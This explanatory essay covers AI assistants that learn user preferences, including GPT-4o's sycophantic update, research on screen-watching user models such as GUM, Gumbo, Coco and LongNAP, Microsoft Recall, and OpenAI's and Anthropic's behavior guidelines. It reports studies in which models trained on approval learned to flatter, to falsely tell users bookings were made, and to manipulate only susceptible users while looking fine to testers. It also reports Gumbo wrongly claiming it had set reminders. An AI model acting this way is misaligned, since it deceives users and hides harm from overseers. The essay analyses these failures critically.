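Language models like ChatGPT go through reinforcement learning, in which each answer they write gets a score. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas, validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

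In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined the existing scores with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

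A hypothetical example shows how such a shift can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. Each possible reply's total score is its main score plus a weight times its chance of getting a thumbs-up.

| Answer | Main score | Chance of thumbs-up | Total with weight 0.5 | Total with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

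Raising the weight on user approval switches training from favoring the honest answer to favoring the flattering one, even though users' opinions haven't changed. Facebook's extra points for angry reactions worked the same way.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the new model's behavior seemed slightly off. But the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback can mislead because people may enjoy flattery today and regret the advice next month. Platforms made a similar mistake when they tested feeds for a week or two.

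OpenAI corrected ChatGPT's flattery much faster than Facebook removed the weight on angry reactions, which took years. Users could see the flattery and post screenshots of absurd replies, but they couldn't see Facebook's ranking formula. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before future releases and treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to withhold a release.

### Learning whom to manipulate

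GPT-4o flattered people quite generally, but a subtler system might flatter only those who respond to it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval could produce such a system. Micah Carroll and his co-author Anca Dragan had earlier simulated recommenders that shift their users' tastes.

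"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" reports experiments that trained small open models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The models reliably learned to game the feedback in four settings, including a therapy-style chat and a booking service. For example, when the booking system failed, the assistant learned to tell users that it had made the reservation, because they rated it before discovering that it hadn't. It also encouraged users who wanted approval for a harmful habit such as drug use.

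The most worrying result was that even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest answers please 70% of ordinary users and 50% of susceptible ones, while manipulative answers please 20% and 100%. Training on user approval would then most reward a model that manipulates only the susceptible users.

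| Strategy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 69.6% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 21.6% |
| Manipulative only with the susceptible 2% | 70.6% |

Targeting raises average approval by only one percentage point, but training reinforces even small gains. A company that looked only at average approval would see a slight improvement, and a tester posing as an ordinary user would see nothing wrong.

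Williams and colleagues tried mixing in standard safety training and using a second model to veto bad answers. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the model learned manipulation that was harder to spot.

The experiments were an early warning about what this kind of training can do, but the researchers deliberately made the conditions unfavorable. They designed users who would reward bad behavior, and trained models on those users' feedback much more directly than a company would if it combined user feedback with other signals. Current models are also far more capable than the ones tested, which could make them better at following the intent behind their training or at identifying susceptible people.

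Later studies found that real people do approve of some answers that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

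*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could undermine a person's judgment, such as those in which Claude confirmed a delusion or wrote a message for the user to send to a partner during a fight. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm.

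Both studies support the first half of Williams and colleagues' argument, that approval can reward the wrong answers. Neither the studies nor the GPT-4o episode showed that a company's assistant has learned to pick out susceptible users. Memory would make such targeting easier to learn, because an assistant could tell from a saved note that a person is lonely or anxious instead of working it out in each conversation.

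## Assistants that watch the screen: Microsoft Recall and general user models

ChatGPT's memory mostly holds things people typed to it. Some other systems record what people do in every program on their computer, which comes much closer to Russell's idea of learning from all behavior. The best known is Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds so that the user can search them later. Recall collects the records an assistant would need to infer what its user wants, but it doesn't make those inferences, though researchers have since built assistants that do.

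### Recall from announcement to release

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new line of Windows computers designed to run AI. Someone who had seen a green jacket online but forgotten where could type "green jacket" into Recall and find the page. Microsoft planned to turn the feature on by default.

Security researchers objected to how Recall stored all this. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* describes an unencrypted database that any app on the machine could extract. The researcher Alexander Hagenah published TotalRecall, a tool that extracted it. A thief who got malware onto the computer for one minute could have taken months of screenshots.

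Microsoft withdrew Recall from the June launch. Engadget reported that users would now have to turn it on themselves and sign in with Windows Hello, which can check a face or fingerprint, and that Microsoft would encrypt the screenshots. According to Windows Central's *Anything sensitive is always encrypted*, the redesign also filtered out passwords and card numbers, kept everything off the cloud and let people uninstall the feature. A timeline by the blogger Vivian Voss dates the test version to November 2024 and the general release to April 2025.

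Some app makers still didn't trust Recall. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking it by default on Windows 11. Microsoft had given apps like Signal no dedicated way to opt out, so Signal used a setting meant to stop people from copying films. The setting blacks out the app in screenshots, but it can also interfere with the screen readers that blind people use. The Brave browser began blocking Recall two months later.

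In March 2026 Hagenah released a new tool that extracted data from the redesigned version of Recall. It needed only an ordinary Windows login and didn't break the encryption. Microsoft replied that this was "not a bypass" and that Recall was working as designed. Both sides have a point, because Windows has to decrypt a screenshot before the user can look at it, and other software running under the same login may be able to read it then. Better encryption can't fully solve this, but storing fewer screenshots would reduce the damage.

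### Storage, other people and the default

People objected to Recall for three different reasons, and the redesign dealt with them unevenly.

It did most about storage. Stealing the database became much harder, even if Hagenah showed that it was still possible.

It also fixed the default, so a person who never opens the settings no longer has a searchable record of everything they have done. Low use after the change wouldn't show that people had rejected Recall, though. The BL:UF reported in September 2026 that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run it.

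The redesign did little for people who send messages to a Recall user. Suppose a woman sends her brother a message about her miscarriage and sets it to disappear after an hour. If his computer takes a screenshot while he reads it, he keeps a searchable copy that she doesn't know about. Encryption protects the copy from thieves, and the opt-in protects him, but she never agreed to the copy being made. Microsoft's filter looks for information like card numbers, not personal disclosures like hers. Signal's block does help her, because it also covers messages on the recipient's screen.

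By October 2026 Microsoft was testing an alternative to Recall called Project Pantheon. Huculak (2026) explains in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that users choose what to save, and nothing records the screen automatically. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) adds that users search what they saved by chatting, and that Pantheon runs in the cloud and has no launch date. Pantheon would therefore hold far less about a person than Recall does, but would store it on Microsoft's servers. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* quoted a user who had never wanted either version. *Windows 11* (2026), a November article on a German investor site, reported that Microsoft apparently still plans to offer Recall more widely after some changes.

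### From a screenshot to a statement

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe a system that watches the screen and draws conclusions. A general user model, or GUM, is a collection of written statements about one person, each with a confidence score. Omar Shaikh tried it on himself while writing the paper, and one of his habits shows how it works:

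1. **Observe.** Shaikh switches between his draft and a video about ice cream. The program takes screenshots when he clicks or types, and an AI model describes them in words.
2. **Audit.** A language model judges from his past behavior whether he would want this information recorded. It should block a bank password, but it lets the ice cream through.
3. **Propose.** The model writes "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing" and gives it a confidence of 6 out of 10.
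4. **Retrieve.** Later, he sends ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. This produces a second statement, also with a confidence of 6, and the system searches for older statements that resemble it.
5. **Revise.** The model combines the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

Each statement also has a decay score, because "is eating ice cream" goes out of date sooner than "is a PhD student". When the system searches its statements, it multiplies each one's relevance by

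exp(−2 × decay × age in days)

In the ice cream example, the revision lowers the decay score from 4 to 1, or from 0.4 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The statement therefore keeps 82% of its relevance after one day instead of 45%.

The word "distracted" goes further than the evidence. The screenshots show that Shaikh looks at recipes while writing, but not that he would rather be working. The paper includes a joke that his advisers would like an assistant that kept him productive, while he suspects that the real him would enjoy procrastinating. The same conflict between impulse and reflection makes engagement hard to interpret, but here the system writes down its guess and Shaikh can disagree with it.

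### Deciding when to interrupt

The researchers built an assistant called Gumbo on top of the GUM. When Shaikh received a wedding invitation, Gumbo, without being asked, found a place to rent a suit within his budget.

An assistant that offers help unasked can easily become a nuisance, so Gumbo compares the expected value of speaking up and staying silent. Let P be the probability that the user wants the suggestion, B its benefit, A the cost of an unwanted interruption and M the cost of missing a chance to help. Gumbo interrupts if

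P × B − (1 − P) × A > −P × M, which gives P > A ÷ (A + B + M).

Suppose B is 6, M is 1 and A is normally 3. Gumbo then shows the suggestion if P is above 30%. If the user has a deadline in an hour, A might rise to 13 and the threshold to 65%. Russell's hotel-booking robot uses similar reasoning to decide whether to ask. But Gumbo's language model makes up all four numbers from its statements about the user, so a wrong statement can distort the whole calculation. The formula also treats each suggestion separately, and so many passed the threshold that the researchers had to limit them to one per minute.

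### How accurate were the statements?

In the first test, 18 people let the system read their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as correct, including all those with the highest confidence. In the second test, five people let Gumbo watch their screens for five days, and 79% of the sampled statements were correct.

Data brokers did far worse, but some of the GUM's statements would be true of almost anyone. One was that a participant knew investing can lose money. Simpler versions of the system, which couldn't look up earlier statements, were also right 73% to 74% of the time. Participants still preferred the full version's statements, an improvement the accuracy figure doesn't show.

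Shaikh and colleagues also conclude that the confidence scores are well calibrated, meaning statements with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Their evidence is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and truth, so lower is better. The score was 0.17 on the email test and 0.28 on the screen test.

These scores are less impressive than they look. A system that gave every statement in the email test a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18. In the screen test, giving every statement 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten the GUM. Most of the error came from assigning too little confidence to true statements. This is the safer mistake because an unsure assistant has more reason to ask. But an assistant can't rely on the GUM's confidence levels to decide when it knows enough to act.

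### Five people and Gumbo

Participants gave 25% of Gumbo's suggestions a 6 or 7 out of 7. One of these was a plan for a cross-country move that accounted for the participant's budget, roommate and moving date. Another 21% were promising, but Gumbo failed to carry them out. For example, it told one man that it had set reminders for a basketball game, but it had no way to send them.

Two of the five participants wanted to keep using Gumbo. All five were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, and one said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Another was nervous for a day and then stopped caring. A third found it scary how well Gumbo understood their way of working, yet talked about giving it access to more of their personal work.

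People reacted most strongly to Gumbo's judgments about them, such as that a participant was unhappy with their job. Some laughed, one felt judged, and one felt understood when Gumbo inferred that email was stressing her out. The participants had marked these judgments as correct, so better accuracy wouldn't have removed the discomfort.

### Predicting the next action

Some of the same researchers also tried to predict what people would do next. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used 1.9 million phone screenshots that 20 people had contributed over four weeks in 2021. Their model, LongNAP, reads a person's last 16 actions, searches its notes on that person's past and predicts the next eight actions. They trained it by comparing its predictions with what the person did.

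About 17% of LongNAP's predictions mostly matched the person's next actions, rising to 26% in the tenth of cases where its confidence was highest. That is a good result for a task with thousands of possible answers, and it beat a larger commercial model, but it is much too low for an assistant to act on without asking. Accuracy also varied a lot from person to person. One participant, who used the phone almost entirely for online surveys, was among the easiest to predict.

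Even perfect predictions might not help the user. If someone puts off work every evening by watching videos, LongNAP scores best by predicting that they will watch more. Shaikh and colleagues also released an assistant that carries out LongNAP's predictions, and it could open those videos for that person. The researchers acknowledge this risk and compare it to filter bubbles and sycophancy. Predicting behavior is simpler than inferring preferences because it needs no user model to link the two, but without one it doesn't distinguish bad habits from cherished goals.

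### Learning when help is welcome

In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained their assistant, Coco, on people's reactions to its help. Coco writes GUM-style statements about the user and learns when to speak up. A thumbs-up counts as a success and a dismissal as a mistake. If Coco stays silent and the user later gets stuck or asks for help, its earlier silence counts as a missed chance to help.

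Ten people used Coco for a week. The researchers measured its timing with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × helpful ÷ (2 × helpful + unwanted + missed)

The average F1 score rose from 0.20 to 0.52, but some of that increase could have happened without any learning. With five helpful, five unwanted and five missed suggestions, F1 is 0.50. If the user stops asking for help, the study records no misses and F1 rises to 0.67, though the suggestions are no better. The study had no comparison group using a version of Coco that didn't learn.

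A test with four simulated users gives a clearer picture of who benefits. These are the F1 scores for one of the models:

| Simulated user | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wants as much automation as possible | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Eager and hands-on | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Wants to learn, and wants help only when stuck | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Reserved | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Learning helped the two users who welcomed assistance but barely helped the others. Meanwhile, the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%.

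Coco's main advance may be privacy. Its screen-watching part ran on each participant's side, on a single consumer graphics card, and the researchers collected only counts of reactions, whereas Gumbo's participants had to send their data to the research team's servers.

Other projects extend the idea beyond screens. *Memento* (2026) is a wearable assistant that stores its user's spoken interactions and brings them up in similar situations. *Before You Say It* (2026) uses language models to predict what people will say, based on their everyday conversations over time.

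### Computer History in ChatGPT

OpenAI has already released a version of this. It first tested Chronicle, which took screenshots, sent some of them to OpenAI's servers and turned them into written memories. In August 2026 it launched a successor, Computer History, for Mac users on certain paid plans that don't show ads.

Computer History records clicks, typing and switches between apps, but not screenshots or sound. It is off by default, and users can exclude particular apps. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* reports that a new summary appeared every ten minutes, one of them nearly 700 words long, and that ChatGPT could then answer questions about the day's work. OpenAI deletes the raw records after 48 hours, but the summaries stay on the computer until the user deletes them. When ChatGPT needs a summary to answer a question, it sends that summary to OpenAI.

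*OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the summaries are also unencrypted. OpenAI's *Chronicle* warned that other programs on the computer could read the Chronicle feature's files, which were of the same kind. This was the main complaint about the first version of Recall. A text summary reveals less than a full set of screenshots, but a thief can read it faster.

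### What a written user model allows

| | Data broker's profile | Written model on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Usually takes a legal request to each broker | The user opens a page or file |
| Reasons for a conclusion | Secret | A GUM keeps the reasoning and the observations behind it |
| Correction | Hard, since people rarely know who holds a profile | The user rewrites the sentence |
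| Deletion | Buyers may keep copies | The user deletes the sentence |
| Storage | Many companies' servers | The user's device, though some systems send data elsewhere for processing |

If a GUM wrongly lists a woman as a single mother, she can see which email caused the mistake and fix it in seconds, whereas she may never find out if a broker makes the same mistake. This large improvement comes mainly from using sentences instead of hidden scores.

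However, control over the text doesn't give users full control over the system. If Shaikh deletes the statement about ice cream but keeps looking at recipes, the GUM may well write it again. Gumbo also treats a thumbs-down as just another observation, as YouTube may do with dislikes. And LongNAP stores part of what it learns in its model's weights rather than in sentences that a user could delete.

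Outsiders can also change what a written model contains. One participant in the email test found false statements about their interests that came from a phishing email. An advertiser could send messages designed to do the same, and every app that relied on the model would then use false information about the user.

### People who never agreed

An assistant that records one person's screen also records the messages other people send them. The sample summary that MacStories published includes the reviewer's exchange of messages with a colleague, Federico Viticci. OpenAI tells users to pause Computer History during calls so that they don't record other people without consent, but the MacStories reviewer doubted that many would bother. Users can hardly get consent from everyone who might email them.

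The GUM's privacy check doesn't solve this. Participants flagged only 7 of 180 statements as violations, but they were judging their own inboxes, and nobody asked the friends whose names appeared in them. The check also learns what is acceptable from the user's behavior. One participant had discussed sensitive topics with other people, and the system wrongly treated this as permission to save those topics. If a user gossips freely, the check would presumably allow the system to record gossip.

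Storing the model locally makes leaks less likely, but the friend still can't see, correct or delete what it contains. A system could protect friends by ignoring everything other people write, but it would then learn much less about its user. Gumbo's plan for the cross-country move drew on the participant's conversation with a roommate, who had not signed up for the study.

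## What carries over to assistants, and what does not

Gumbo and Coco watch people more closely than most ad networks did, but they do it to help the people they watch. Advertising and recommenders may therefore be a poor guide to how such assistants will turn out, though that depends largely on which of the earlier systems' problems came from serving advertisers and which came from guessing what people want.

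### Why assistants might do better

Platforms funded by advertising answer to advertisers, whereas a user who pays for an assistant can cancel it. Users will also soon notice some of an assistant's mistakes, such as booking the wrong train. Advertisers had no easy way to check the labels they bought, which is partly why brokers kept selling bad ones.

A feed also has a fixed target. Its predictions of what people will click on may be uncertain, but its goal is always clicks. Russell's machine is uncertain about the goal itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he points out that this uncertainty matters only if the machine can still learn more. Otherwise it can pursue the average of the possible goals. If Robbie, the hotel-booking robot from the first section, couldn't learn more by asking Harriet, it would book the room, because the room's average value to her is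 +10.

Feeds gave companies little chance to ask people what they wanted. Nobody scrolling past 200 videos will answer a question about each one, and few people press even one feedback button. But people already talk to assistants, so someone planning a trip can easily answer one more question in a sentence.

Russell also compares the machine to an employee. Employers have to give employees reasons to act in the employer's interest, but a machine has no interests of its own. In theory, a machine playing an assistance game will generally let people switch it off and avoid disturbing things when it doesn't know how much people value them. Even if it knows nothing about their preferences, it will tend to give them more options. The goal of maximizing clicks doesn't lead a feed to do any of these things.

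### Why they might repeat old mistakes

Comparing an assistant to an employee leaves out the company that makes the assistant. An assistant is more like a worker an agency sends to your house, and the agency may have its own plans for what the worker learns there. OpenAI can already use chats and memories to choose ads, and Meta ranks people's feeds using what they tell its assistant. A company can also find a new use for its records years after collecting them.

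In the potato chip model, even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can make them worse off if it judges their happiness by session length. Something similar happened with ChatGPT's flattering update, which came more than nine months before ChatGPT had any ads.

Uncertainty protects people only if the machine considers the right possibilities. The proof that an assistance-game machine won't leave people worse off depends on assumptions about the range of preferences the machine starts with. An assistant that assumes people choose what they like, apart from random slips, will never consider that a man watches a fourth episode every night because he finds it hard to stop. It will become certain that he wants the fourth episode and have no reason to ask him.

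The analogy is weakest for harms that came from serving advertisers, as long as the assistant's maker doesn't serve them too. It is much stronger for mistakes about what people want, because changing who pays doesn't make behavior easier to interpret.

### Preferences and mistakes can look the same

Choosing a better formula would not fully solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function R scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The planner p turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and blind spots. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation:

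p(R) = π

A machine sees only π and has to work back to R. Suppose a woman always takes an umbrella when it rains. Both of these explanations fit:

- She wants to stay dry and always picks the best way to do it.
- She wants to get wet and always picks the worst way to do it.

The two explanations assume opposite wants and opposite ways of planning. These differences cancel out, so both explanations make the same predictions about everything she will ever do.

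It seems absurd that she wants to get wet. We usually rule out absurd explanations with Occam's razor, which favors the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing the wants and the planning takes very little extra code, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behavior are useless, such as that she wants nothing and acts by reflex, or that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. A realistic explanation would probably take more code because it would have to include people's particular biases. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation would take more code but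 don't prove it, since nobody has formally defined what makes an explanation realistic.

Watching for longer doesn't help, because the result already assumes complete knowledge of π. The machine could watch the woman on every rainy day of her life without ruling out either explanation. Acting cautiously doesn't help either, because whatever the machine does for her, some set of preferences fits everything it has observed and makes its choices at least half as bad as the worst possible ones.

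Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example from poker in which both sets of preferences are believable. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding. Someone who sees only the call can't tell whether she wants the money and trusts the odds, or whether she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and thinks his confidence means he has the better cards.

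### What fills the gap

People still manage to work out what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. Examples might be that people usually dislike being cold and wet, that they give in to temptation more easily when it is close, and that they mostly mean what they say. Psychology can supply some of these. Researchers have built systems that estimate a person's preferences along with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning.

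It also helps when people say what they want. If Alice tells a friend that she likes Bob, the friend has a good idea why she called. But her words are also behavior, and someone who always picked the worst way to get what she wanted would also say the wrong thing, so the friend has to assume that Alice means what she says. That assumption is very safe when someone orders a coffee, but less safe when they predict how much television they will watch next month.

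For practical purposes, this is a good reply to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Language models learn from text in which people constantly explain one another's behavior, so they pick up many of these assumptions. The GUM relied on one when it called Shaikh "distracted" by ice cream recipes.

But people don't all share the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A company could also pick assumptions that suit its business. If it treats every purchase as proof that the buyer wanted the product, it will conclude that manipulative ads help customers get what they want.

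An assistant that assumes people choose badly could cause the opposite problem. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine designed to satisfy an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. Their mathematics doesn't yet include self-determination. A machine will give no weight to people's wish to decide for themselves unless its designers count that wish as valuable.

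### Privacy as a preference

Designers can leave out privacy in the same way. In the basic assistance game, the machine sees what the person does, and the watching itself makes neither of them worse off. But Russell's definition of preferences covers everything a person cares about, so it includes not wanting to be watched.

Suppose an assistant has to choose between two hotels for a woman. The right one is worth 10 to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. The assistant can guess correctly 60% of the time, so guessing is worth 6 on average. If it read all her messages, it would know the right one for certain, which would be worth 4 more, but she would mind the reading as much as losing 5. It could also ask her, which would take time she values at 1.

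| What the assistant does | Value of the hotel | Cost to her | Total | Total if the assistant ignores privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Asks her | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Reads her messages | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If an assistant considers the user's loss of privacy, it asks her what she prefers, or guesses if it can't ask. If it ignores that loss, it reads her messages, which is the worst of the three options for her.

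The value of perfect observation over guessing is the chance of a wrong guess times what is at stake, or 0.4 × 10 = 4. Once the assistant knows her well enough to guess correctly 90% of the time, that value falls to 0.1 × 10 = 1. So an assistant that took her privacy into account would have less reason to watch her as it got to know her, at least until her tastes changed.

In practice, an assistant would have a hard time knowing that the privacy cost is 5. It can't learn from her behavior how much she minds being watched without watching her first. Even then, her choices might not reveal it, since they may depend on the default, as in the gift card experiment.

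An average isn't much use either, because people differ. If half of users would lose 1 and the other half 9, the average is still 5, and an assistant that relied on it would never read anyone's messages. If it asked each user for permission, it could help those who don't much mind.

The table also leaves out the woman's friends, whose messages the assistant would read. How a machine should weigh several people's interests is one of the open problems Russell lists.

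### When people know they are being watched

Being watched can also change what people do. This chilling effect hides the people who may most need help. Suppose a tenth of an assistant's users are worried about a certain illness. In private, 80% of them would look it up, but only 20% do so when they know the assistant can see. Of the other users, 5% look it up out of curiosity. If a user hasn't looked it up, an assistant that expects people to behave as they do in private will put the chance that she is worried at about 2%, when it is actually about 9%.

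Other people change their behavior to train the system. Cen, Ilyas and Madry tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) with a music player they had built. They varied what participants knew about the recommendation algorithm and how much their actions would affect later results. The experiment and a survey suggest that people commonly adapt their behavior to shape future recommendations. The study also ruled out the possibility that participants were mainly trying to do what they thought the researchers wanted.

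Suppose a man enjoys a pop song at +1 but expects playing it to bring lots of similar songs into his feed, which he values at −2. The total is −1, so he usually skips it. After three skips, a system that applies the noisy-choice formula to the song alone, starting from even odds that he values it at +1 or −1, will assign a 95% probability to his disliking it. The error does no harm in his feed, because he didn't want more songs like it. But if an assistant uses the same record to choose music for his birthday party, it will leave out a song he enjoys.

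An assistance game allows for this, because the machine can treat the skips as an attempt to teach it something. But what the skips mean depends on what the man thinks the machine will do with them, and most people have only a vague idea how such systems work. It would be easier to let him say that he likes the song but doesn't want more like it.

### OpenAI on instructions

OpenAI gives what people say a larger role than Russell's third principle might suggest. Its Model Spec is a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, OpenAI says it wants its models to serve what people value and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of that. Past conversations and memories also count as evidence.

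OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a new section on using evidence about a user's preferences. KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a preference the model has inferred may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. The model should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't treat a one-time request as a lasting preference.

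One of the Spec's examples closely resembles the problem of the user who asks for fewer celebrity videos and then clicks on three, leaving the feed to guess from the clicks what they want. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) describes a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks it to order a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait before deciding, instead of simply placing the order or flatly refusing.

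*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model will fail people in situations they didn't foresee if it follows instructions too literally or aims for immediate approval. The passage also warns against the opposite mistake, in which a model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and puts its own judgment in place of theirs. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made." By this standard, an assistant shouldn't book Lillian's train just because it correctly predicts that she will want to visit her mother.

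These are sensible rules, but OpenAI's main principle, "faithfulness to human intent", doesn't mean loyalty to the user alone. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users direct the model within limits set by OpenAI and each app's developers. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

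### Anthropic on engagement and reliance

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make the comparison with engagement-based media in *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses in training that describes the values and behavior it wants from Claude. They write that media designed for engagement can fail people in the long run, and that Claude should be engaging only in the way "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" is. People return to such a friend because the friendship is good for them, not out of compulsion.

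Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it more than they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to become a better programmer. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to. Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and not assume too much about what the person "really" wants.

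This test prioritizes what people want on reflection, as Kleinberg and colleagues do. That priority is a normative assumption, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it, whereas Facebook's users learned about its ranking weights only from a leak.

But Anthropic can't tell from usage alone whether Claude passes the test, just as a video site can't tell from session lengths. Users' approval ratings may mislead too, as the study of Claude conversations suggested. Asking people months later, or offering them limits in advance as the time-limit experiment did, would provide better evidence.

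The comparison with a friend also has a weakness, because friends don't charge for their company. Askell and colleagues describe Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success. A flat subscription gives a company less reason than ads do to prolong each conversation, since longer conversations cost more to run. But a subscription still gives the company a reason to make its assistant hard to give up.

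### Limits on data and duties of loyalty

Rules about how a model should behave don't settle how much data a company should have. One way to limit that data is data minimization, which means collecting and keeping only what a task needs. The case for it is stronger if more data of the same kind adds little, as with the habitual viewer in the first section.

But missing context can be harmful, as it could be for the user who takes lithium. Deleting the raw records also helps only partly if the conclusions drawn from them remain, as Computer History's summaries do.

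Local processing keeps records on the user's device, away from the company and its advertisers. Coco already watches the screen this way, so local processing is practical for at least some assistants. It doesn't protect the records from malware or from a jealous partner who knows the password. It also doesn't make the assistant's inferences more accurate, though letting people read and edit their user model helps with that.

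Contextual integrity means that information should flow in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. KIberblick reports that the Model Spec now requires this. If a user has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant, an email it drafts to her coworkers shouldn't reveal the pregnancy. The idea could also protect people who never agreed to use an assistant, such as the woman whose message about her miscarriage ended up in her brother's screenshots.

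An assistant has to work out what each setting allows, and it may learn the wrong lesson from a user who gossips. The Spec covers only what the model does, not the separate system that chooses ads, so the pregnancy could still affect which ads the user sees.

None of these measures controls what a company does with data it has good reason to hold. Fiduciary duties, which legally require lawyers and trustees to act in their clients' interests and avoid conflicts of interest, might. If a law applied a strict version of them to companies that run assistants, a company probably couldn't use a conversation about someone's divorce to sell ads to law firms, even if the user had never found the setting that prevents it.

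Such duties would be hard to enforce in close cases, because a court would have to decide whether a recommendation served the user, often without knowing what the user wanted. Companies, which have shareholders to satisfy, would also resist them. But courts face similar difficulties with human advisers and can still punish the clearest betrayals. A duty to the user would do little for the user's friends and relatives, however, and even a perfectly loyal assistant could misunderstand what its user wants.
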